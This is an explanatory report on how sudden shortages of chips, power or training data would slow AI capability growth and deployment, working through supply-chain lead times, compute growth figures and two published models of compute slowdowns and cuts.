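# How sudden shortages of compute or training data affect the pace of AI development and deployment

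## What a sudden shortage is and how it reaches AI development

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, takes huge amounts of chips, electricity and data to build and run. One company, based in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the chips. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. With supply this tight, suddenly losing any one input could set AI back. How far depends on how much is lost, for how long, and what developers decide to cut.

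### Terms

Compute is the work that AI chips do, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). People in the industry also use the word loosely for the chips themselves. Developers use research compute for experiments, AI agents that do research, and training runs, in which a model learns from data. They use serving compute, also called inference compute, to run finished models for users.

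A developer short of chips has to decide which side of this split to cut. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at roughly half and half in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. Most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to the final training runs that produce a finished model. Because these final runs take a minority of the chips, a developer can often protect them by cutting other uses.

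Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For both chips and data, the stock is what a developer already holds, and the flow is what arrives in each period. If a chip factory burns down, its flow of new chips stops, but the chips already in data centres keep working.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. Deployment pacing is how fast, to whom and in what stages a developer releases a finished model. A shortage can affect one without affecting the other. For example, a developer with enough research compute but too little serving compute may finish a model on time but release it late, or only to customers who pay more.

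### Three kinds of shortage

A supply shock is a fall in supply that comes faster than buyers had planned for. A war, an earthquake or a missing ingredient can cut the output of chips or electricity below what buyers had counted on, and every buyer downstream then competes for a smaller total.

In other cases, demand outgrows supply without any disruption to production, which may even be growing quickly. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), rough proxies for the use of AI models grow about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grows a little more than threefold. Higher prices, queues and usage limits then determine who gets the chips. This kind of shortage can arrive suddenly because a popular product can gain users in weeks, while a data centre takes years to build.

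In the last kind of shortage, one party loses access while the world's total supply stays the same. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. Companies can lose access too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. A provider could in principle cut off part of their supply overnight. Chips that one buyer loses can go to another, so the party that loses access may fall far behind with little effect on the frontier, the best capability available anywhere.

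Real cases mix these. A small fall in supply does more damage when demand has already used up any spare supply, and the market for AI chips has had little to spare for years. The effect also depends on whether the loss hits the flow of new supply or the stock already in use. An export ban on new chips leaves the old ones running, while a power cut idles chips that a developer had already paid for and planned around.

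### From the chip factory to the release

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses those machines, along with chemicals and industrial gases, in factories called fabs to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory that sits beside the dies. TSMC then joins the memory and dies in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into data centres, or sit in warehouses if there isn't enough electricity to run them. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

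Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. In 2025 the slowest were packaging and memory. Epoch AI, in a study of the chip supply chain, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. This suggests that a shortage of packaging or memory would hurt AI companies more than a shortage of logic dies. If fabs lost a tenth of their output of logic dies, AI companies could probably outbid makers of phones and laptops for what remained. They could replace little of a similar loss of HBM this way, because they already use almost all of it.

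The table below gives usual lead times. The lags within chip-making come from that same study. The times for buying chips and for building come from a separate Epoch AI analysis, except for the gigawatt-scale data centre figure, which comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Step | Usual lead time |
|---|---|
| Lithography equipment | 12 to 18 months for delivery |
| Fab | about 2 years for a major upgrade, 4 to 5 years for a new one |
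| Logic dies | made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships |
| High-bandwidth memory | needed at least 8 weeks before shipment |
| Packaging | about 8 weeks before shipment |
| Buying chips by the tens of thousands | about half a year |
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years, or about 2 years at gigawatt scale |
| Very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Training run | at least 6 months after the chips are on |
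| Release | the developer's choice |

The training figure has the weakest support. Alderson's personal blog post *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* offers it as a likely minimum time from switching on a chip to finishing a training run.

The table shows two kinds of delay: the months a chip takes to move through the supply chain, and the years it takes to expand the chain's capacity. The first determines how soon a shock is felt. If TSMC stopped making logic dies tomorrow, shipments of finished chips could continue for about 16 weeks on work already in progress, and for longer if designers held inventory. Adding six months for training, the first model affected by the missing chips would be one due about ten months after the stop, not counting the time to install the chips. Users could notice much sooner, since a chip can start serving them as soon as it is running. The second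 delay determines how long recovery takes when a shock destroys capacity that can't be rented elsewhere, such as a leading-edge fab. A developer that loses a data centre, by contrast, may be able to rent another within days if the market has any to spare.

### How fast things normally grow

A delay can only be measured against a plan, and in AI the plan is steep exponential growth. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of compute capacity is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the flow of computing power from chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

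Both figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of simple 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method has known faults. It relies on chips' specifications on paper, and it counts delivered chips that are not yet running. It also ignores retired chips, on the ground that recent deliveries far exceed the number of chips old enough to scrap.

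The stock of AI compute can grow faster than the chip sales that add to it, but only for a while. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, then settled to growth of 2.5 times a year. The stock was still small when the larger deliveries began, so each quarter's sales enlarged it greatly. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth must slow towards that rate. There are signs that it already has. In November 2026, Epoch AI's index *AI chips* listed a finding that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

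Another reason to treat the 3.4 figure as approximate is that Epoch AI described an earlier estimate, 3.3 times a year since 2022, as growth in total capacity, although its analysts had fitted it to quarterly sales. Still, 3.4 is the published figure for capacity, and 2.5 to 3.4 times a year is a safe range for the growth developers have come to expect.

The computing power used by individual developers and models has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have used more chips at once, better chips, and longer runs.

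The usual measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. A high score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one, and the scale can continue after models have mastered any single test. The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 10.

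The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year when it fits the trend from September 2024, the month OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Recent scores are consistent with these estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 166 in September 2026, a gain of 16 points in thirteen months. The normal gain is therefore 14 to 16 points a year, or a little over one point a month.

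### A six-month stop, worked through

The following calculation estimates the effect of a temporary stop in chip deliveries. It is this report's own arithmetic, which ignores chip retirement and assumes the stock would otherwise grow by a factor of 3.4 each year.

If the world's stock of compute starts at 1 and grows as planned, it reaches 1.84 after six months (the square root of 3.4), 3.4 after one year and 11.56 after two. If no chips arrive for the first six months, the stock stays at 1, without the planned 0.84 in deliveries. When deliveries resume, the stock is 54% of its planned level and six months behind schedule.

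How far the stock stays behind plan depends on what the factories deliver next. Suppose first that they resume the original schedule, delivering each month the amount planned for that month. After one year the stock is 3.4 minus 0.84, or 2.56, which is 75% of plan. It was due to reach 2.56 after 9.2 months, so it is 2.8 months late. After two years the stock is still 0.84 short, but the planned stock is much larger, so the actual stock is at 93% of plan and less than a month late.

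Suppose instead that production capacity also stopped growing during the stop because no fab expanded. Deliveries in the first month back would then only match what was planned for the first missed month. Every later delivery would also be six months late, and the stock would remain at 54% of plan for as long as the growth rate held.

| Time since the stop began | Deliveries resume on the original schedule | Growth of production set back by six months |
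|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54% of plan, 6 months late | 54% of plan, 6 months late |
| 1 year | 75% of plan, 2.8 months late | 54% of plan, 6 months late |
| 2 years | 93% of plan, 0.7 months late | 54% of plan, 6 months late |

The stock recovers quickly in the middle column because most of its chips are recent. When the stock grows 3.4 times a year, about 70% of the chips in existence at the end of a year arrived during that year, so the deliveries missed over a few months soon become small compared with later ones. Recovery takes longer when growth is slower. At 2.5 times a year, the same stop leaves the stock 3.5 months late after one year and 1.3 months late after two.

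Most real shocks would fall somewhere between the two columns, and a few would fall outside them. If a port closes while the fabs keep working, the delayed chips arrive later all at once, and the gap may disappear. An earthquake that wrecks a half-built fab moves the outcome towards the right-hand column. A stoppage lasting years would also make the assumption about retirement false, because old chips would start to fail or fall out of use with nothing to replace them.

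The size of a shortage doesn't directly determine how much capability is lost. Six months of missing chips would set progress back about 7 or 8 ECI points if progress exactly tracked the stock of compute, but there is no good reason to think it does. Developers can shift chips from serving to research, and better algorithms get more out of the chips they have. The two published models of a compute cut estimate the lost capability, one for slower compute growth and the other for a developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips.

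### Why a slowdown is a different problem

Compute growth may also slow without an accident. Epoch AI argues that it probably will, because lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, grows with the amount of compute. Lead time was close to zero when developers could rent the chips they needed. At $3 billion of compute they need a new data centre, and at around $300 billion someone has to build new fabs. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

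Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They fund one step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next, and each wait is longer than the last. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when the analysis appeared, growing 2.2 times a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but including lead times delays it to about 2035.

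That estimate is uncertain. According to the same analysis, the added delay might be as little as four months per tenfold increase. Developers in a hurry have also built much faster than usual; Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before a model reaches the market, which would shorten the wait between steps.

Even if the estimate is right, five years lost this way would differ from five years lost to a blockade. The delay from a slowdown builds up from zero, while the delay from a temporary shock is greatest on the day deliveries resume and then shrinks, provided production has kept growing. Developers can also see a slowdown coming and prepare by signing contracts early, applying for permits before they have the money, or giving training a larger share of the chips they hold. Epoch AI expected that last step to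 keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. A developer that loses its deliveries without warning can only reallocate the chips it already has, while customers are using many of them.

A sudden shock and slow replacement of capacity can compound each other. Destroying a chip fab does more damage when a new one takes four or five years to build than it would have when frontier AI developers relied on rented chips.

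## First model: the growth of compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach a given level of capability if developers' compute kept growing, but more slowly. It concludes that capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of capabilities.

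They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people two hours. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

METR (2026) cautions that people cannot necessarily hand over all tasks shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Top engineers would also finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR timed. A model with a one-month horizon is therefore much less capable than an AI employee who can work unsupervised for a month.

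### How the model works

In this model, an AI system's time horizon is assumed to depend only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (how much capability a unit of training compute yields). Doubling training compute would therefore lengthen the horizon as much as doubling software efficiency.

Software efficiency itself comes from research. Here Whitfill and colleagues adapt a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate, with experiments as the only input:

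growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As A rises, the same amount of experimenting gives smaller proportional gains. Software efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that in the long run:

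growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Both parts of effective compute now depend on chips. If developers expand training and experiments at the same pace, effective compute grows at a fixed multiple of that pace.

Compute and time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these equations, that can happen only if a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. Economists call this percentage an elasticity, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45. Ten times the effective compute would then give a horizon about 2.8 times as long. With a constant elasticity, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

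Growth rates here are exponential, so halving one means doubling the doubling time. Compute that had been growing fourfold a year would grow twofold.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To test whether the elasticity is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so within a family, training compute varies while software efficiency stays about the same. If the elasticity is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

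A single shared slope roughly fits the 30 data points, accounting for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each group its own starting level (R-squared 0.906). The horizons are rough, though, because the team tested Llama directly on METR's tasks but less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

The line also flattened among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, while frontier developers have probably enlarged the text along with the model. Training a large model on too little text wastes some of the compute. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with a published formula that predicts a model's training error from its size and its amount of text. They calculated each model's error, then the least compute that could have reached it. When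 they used that figure instead of actual compute, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

They do not consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains after the correction. A gently flattening curve fits even better, with an R-squared of 0.972. They also note that the data can't distinguish their model from any other with constant elasticity.

A larger gap is that the test covers only training compute, so it doesn't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms at the rate assumed in the model.

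### The forecast

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They combined this with OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as it does between 2029 and 2030. On these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

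Under that slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years later.

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because it lengthens every later doubling of the time horizon. A milestone that is five doublings away when growth slows is delayed five times as long as a milestone that is one doubling away. Requiring 80% reliability has the same effect as choosing a longer task, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon and more doublings remain.

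For example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours needs about 3.4 doublings to reach one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, this takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the model reaches the target in 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months. A working year of about 2,000 hours is another 3.6 doublings away, so the total delay in reaching it is 28 months.

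This example uses a four-month doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues used seven months, and later estimates are shorter. At seven months, going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 24 months on trend and 47 if compute growth halves.

The forecast depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's projections, which may have changed since 2025, and the paper presents the scenario mainly as an illustration. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, and the one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

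### Weak points

Compute and time horizon rose together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because developers' budgets and staff also grew quickly in the same years. The Llama and Qwen test reduces this problem for training compute, since little else varied within each family. For experimental compute, the causal claim remains an assumption.

In the paper's estimates, better algorithms and more training compute contribute roughly equally to the growth of effective compute. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate even if developers ran fewer experiments, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about a quarter, not a half. The 27 months in the example would then become about 18.

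The recent acceleration also fits the model poorly. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and the horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Under the model, compute for training and experiments would therefore also have to grow about eightfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grows fourfold. Something other than the growth of total compute probably sped up progress.

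The acceleration may come from a change in how developers use their chips. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers expanded this stage from a small base to nearly the scale of pretraining, the first and largest training stage. They can do that only once, so according to the post, the effect will probably bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year if the acceleration stops soon. In that case, seven months would be a safer doubling time for long forecasts than four.

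The proportional rule describes the long run, so a brief shock needs different treatment. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress has already adjusted to the new growth rate of compute, but this adjustment takes months. They also ignore the time between receiving chips and releasing a model.

If chip deliveries stop for six months, the proportional rule implies that the horizon stops growing at once. The full equations give a milder result, because the chips already in place can still run experiments. If β is 1, an illustrative value, and software efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year, the paper's estimate, then efficiency would still rise 1.6-fold over the six months, compared with 1.9-fold without the stop. If training compute also stays flat when it was due to grow 1.84-fold, the horizon lengthens by about 25% instead of 75%.

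The main equations also leave out research labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and find that halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have used the wrong weight for labour. They set it at 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill (2025), but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates 0.67 as the weight of compute. Correcting this brings the cut closer to 50%, so including human staff makes little difference to the forecast.

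### Whether AI researchers could replace missing compute

AI systems that do research could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would fail if AI began to improve its own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips, a scenario others call a software intelligence explosion. Even without such an explosion, a developer short of chips would benefit if AI systems doing research could make the same progress with fewer experiments.

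Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He uses a standard economic formula in which the parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, extra labour helps less and less, and progress can't exceed a ceiling while compute is fixed.

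Epoch AI argued that compute would be a bottleneck, citing an estimate from American manufacturing equivalent to a ρ of −0.4. Davidson calculates that this value would cap software progress at about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a developer had. With a ρ of −0.2, the cap would be about 30 times. He considers a cap below ten times implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

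He expects AI research to be more flexible than manufacturing for several reasons. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of extra workers but not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to a frontier training run matter, and that better algorithms don't let a developer run more of them. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This argument is good but not conclusive, since the number of researchers rose over the same decade and may have hidden the effect of the lost capacity.

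The same formula also shows how much research labour a developer would need to keep software progress on pace after losing research compute. The table gives the results, assuming, as Davidson does, that both inputs are equally important at the start.

| Research compute left | Labour needed if ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.9 times | 29 times |
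| A tenth | 10 times | 81 times | no amount is enough |

The choice of ρ hardly matters after a mild shortage, but it determines whether a developer can recover from a severe one. The figures cover only software progress, and a developer would still have less compute for training. They also rest on the assumption that labour is separate from compute, although AI systems that do research run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. A chip shortage would reduce this AI labour as well as the number of experiments.

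*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and researchers could replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, one input can readily replace the other, and near 0, more of one is almost useless without more of the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so if the two are good substitutes, firms should have responded by using much more compute per researcher.

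The results depend on how the compute input is measured. If it is measured as total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour could replace much of the missing compute. If it is measured as the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean labour could replace almost none.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, and they warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the other estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

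Much of the dispute is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that most important software innovations require experimental compute to discover and work only at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, similarly reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. If they are right, AI researchers with few chips could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to identify the ones that matter. Erdil still gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

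Early results also suggest limits to what AI research agents can do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The experiment covered only one task, and agents are improving fast, but it gives little reason to expect that a developer could replace lost experiments today by running more agents.

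Ho and Whitfill want to settle the question by experiment, for example by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing their software progress. Theoretical work has not settled it yet either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model shortages of training and experimental compute.

The length of a shortage may matter as much as its size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's best algorithms may work best at large scale because developers expected ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stayed scarce, developers would have reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as some academic labs already do. A sudden cut would leave them, at least at first, with algorithms designed for more chips than they had.

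## Second model: a developer loses nine-tenths of its compute

Whitfill and colleagues found that capability growth is proportional to compute growth. This finding applies when chips arrive more slowly than before, but it does not cover a developer that suddenly loses most of the chips it already has. A 2026 analysis of that case estimates that if a developer's research compute fell to a tenth of its level and stayed there, AI progress would be about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

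The analysis compares how long a developer takes to get from one capability milestone to a later one in two scenarios. In both, compute and labour stop growing when the developer reaches the first milestone, but in one, research compute also drops tenfold at that point. The slowdown factor is the time taken with the cut divided by the time taken without it. A step that would take one year with frozen compute takes about six years after the cut.

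### The AI Futures Model

The analysis extends the AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The original model predicts when AI will automate AI research and how fast capabilities will grow afterwards. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. A later one is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call the period between these two milestones "takeoff".

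As in the first model, capability depends on effective compute. The difference is that AI systems also do research. More capable AI does more of the coding, so the developer can set up experiments faster. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how much experimenting gets done. The model multiplies that by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and calls the result research effort. Research effort then improves the software:

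growth rate of A = research effort ÷ A^β

A and β mean the same as in the first model. Better software leads to more capable AI, which does more of the research.

A lack of chips limits this loop. The model uses the same kind of formula as Davidson to combine coding labour and experiment compute, and its median value for ρ is −0.155, within the range he considers most likely. By one estimate from the model, even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort only about 15-fold, though this is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200.

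The group interviewed and surveyed AI researchers to find out how much research depends on compute. It concluded that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an elasticity λ of about 0.4 (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). By the same estimates, a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles research effort.

A reader commenting on Josephson's article calculated a similar elasticity, 0.43, from survey figures behind AI 2027, the group's earlier forecast. At that value, a developer left with a fifth of its compute would improve its algorithms half as fast. The agreement adds little evidence, because both numbers come from the same group's surveys. Probably few researchers have worked through a tenfold cut in compute, so their answers are largely guesses.

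If research effort were all that mattered, a tenfold cut would make progress 2.5 times slower. The estimated slowdown is more than twice as large because the developer also has less compute for training.

### Why the trained model survives the cut

A developer's chips limit how much training and how many experiments it can run each month. Its best model is the accumulated result of past training. If the developer loses nine-tenths of its chips, it still has the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned. The developer can keep improving that model, though more slowly, and can use it to help with research.

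The analysis expresses this in one equation:

increase in Q per year = T × A

Q is the effective compute accumulated in the best model, T is the training compute spent per year, and A is software efficiency when that compute is spent. A new algorithm makes only future training more productive.

Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute to train its best model and then discovers an algorithm that doubles software efficiency. To add another 100 units of effective compute, it must use 50 units to train with the new algorithm. If this training would have taken a month with all its chips, it takes ten months with a tenth of them.

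Other models of AI progress, including the original AI Futures Model, calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by current software efficiency. This shortcut is reasonable while compute grows smoothly, but it gives poor estimates after a sudden cut. According to the analysis, neither of the two obvious ways to apply it works in that case.

One way to model the loss, dividing accumulated training compute by ten, exaggerates the damage. It makes capability fall tenfold immediately, as though the developer had to delete its best model and retrain it on a smaller budget.

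The other approach is to keep the accumulated total and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate. The total hardly changes over the next year or so, but software keeps improving, and the formula applies each improvement to all the compute ever used. Since software provides most of the growth in effective compute, the cut appears to slow progress by half or less. This understates the damage, because the formula gives the developer the benefit of new algorithms without counting the compute needed to train with them.

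### How progress falls and partly recovers

The rate of progress is the growth rate of Q, or T × A ÷ Q. On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth of its previous value while A and Q stay the same, so the rate of progress also falls to a tenth.

Then it begins to recover. The developer still finds better algorithms, so each remaining unit of training compute contributes more. Meanwhile Q grows slowly, which makes each contribution larger in proportion. If r is the rate of progress and g is the growth rate of T × A, then:

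change in r per year = r × (g − r)

The value of r rises when it is below g and falls when it is above g. With the number of chips fixed, T is constant and g is the growth rate of software efficiency. Progress therefore recovers towards that rate, which is lower than before because the developer runs fewer experiments.

Suppose that effective compute and software efficiency were both growing 3.5-fold a year before the cut, that λ is 0.4 and β is 1, and, for simplicity, that AI does none of the research. In the year after the cut, effective compute grows by 16%. It would have tripled if compute had been frozen instead of cut. The rate of progress recovers only partly, rising from 10% of its old level to about 15% in the third year, then declines as new ideas become harder to find.

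| Increase in effective compute | Time with compute frozen | Time after a tenfold cut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7 months | 4 years | 6.8 times |
| Tenfold | 2.7 years | 15 years | 5.6 times |
| Hundredfold | 10.5 years | 54 years | 5.2 times |

The times are long because the example assumes that better AI doesn't speed up research. The last column is more informative, and shows that the slowdown is greatest for the nearest milestones and falls towards a constant (5 for these values of λ and β) for later ones. A developer's next release would therefore be delayed more, relative to its original schedule, than the long-run factor implies.

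### Deriving the slowdown factor

The long-run factor follows from the two equations above. Compute falls by a factor of c, here 10, and progress slows by a factor of N. We compare the developer after the cut with the same developer under frozen compute, when each reaches capability Q.

After the recovery, progress runs at the rate of software progress in both cases, so T × A ÷ Q equals the growth rate of A. The cut makes T c times smaller and the rate of progress N times smaller. Since Q is the same, the developer with fewer chips must have software c ÷ N times as efficient to reach the same capability with less training.

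Those better algorithms make further progress harder. The growth rate of A is N times lower for two reasons: research effort is c^λ times smaller, and ideas are (c ÷ N)^β times harder to find. Therefore:

N = c^λ × (c ÷ N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = c^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

The extreme cases make sense. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and N reflects only the loss of research effort. It equals c^λ, which is 2.5 for a tenfold cut. If β is very large, better software is almost impossible to get, so the developer has to make up the missing training with time, and N approaches 10.

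The next table gives N for a tenfold cut in compute. The λ = 0.4 column uses the survey estimate. During takeoff λ should be higher, because AI supplies plenty of coding labour and compute becomes the main limit on experiments. In the AI Futures Model, λ rises to 0.65 by default when labour is unlimited.

| β | N if λ = 0.4 | N if λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
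| 2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

Past growth gives a rough estimate of β. The forecasters estimate that experiment compute grows about threefold a year and human labour twofold, which together raise research effort about 1.8-fold. If software efficiency has grown steadily at 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, β is about 0.5. The analysis itself suggests that the rate today may be as high as tenfold a year, which would put β at about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty in the slowdown factor comes from this disagreement, and the other main source is the survey-based elasticity.

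### What the simulations add

The derivation treats λ as fixed, but in the full model λ changes as AI takes over more of the research. The median of 6 and the interval from 3.5 to 8 therefore come from many simulations of the cut, with parameters drawn from the forecasters' probability distributions. With the parameters set to their medians, the factor varied only between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI was when the cut came.

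A cut two years before the Automated Coder has a slightly smaller effect, with a median of about 5. The higher λ during takeoff probably explains the difference. Before takeoff, human engineers do much of the work, and losing compute doesn't reduce their ability.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives mid-2028 as his median date for the Automated Coder, while his colleague Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. A cut two years before the Automated Coder would fall in mid-2026 on Kokotajlo's forecast and mid-2028 on Lifland's. For a cut in late 2026, the factor of 5 is therefore a better guide than 6.

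The formula also gives a rough estimate of the slowdown from smaller cuts. The table below uses the exponent at which a tenfold cut causes a sixfold slowdown. The ranges come from using the exponents at which the same cut causes a 3.5-fold or eightfold slowdown.

| Research compute left | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Half | 1.7 times | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| A quarter | 2.9 times | 2.1 to 3.5 |
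| A tenth | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 |

A developer that lost half of its research compute would thus lose rather less than half of its speed. The estimates for smaller cuts are also easier to believe, because they depend less on the assumption of a constant elasticity.

### Assumptions that could change the estimate

The analysis cuts training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. This assumption is less restrictive than it may seem, because the best long-run division between training and experiments in the formula doesn't depend on the total. A developer that divided its chips well before the cut therefore has no reason to change the division afterwards.

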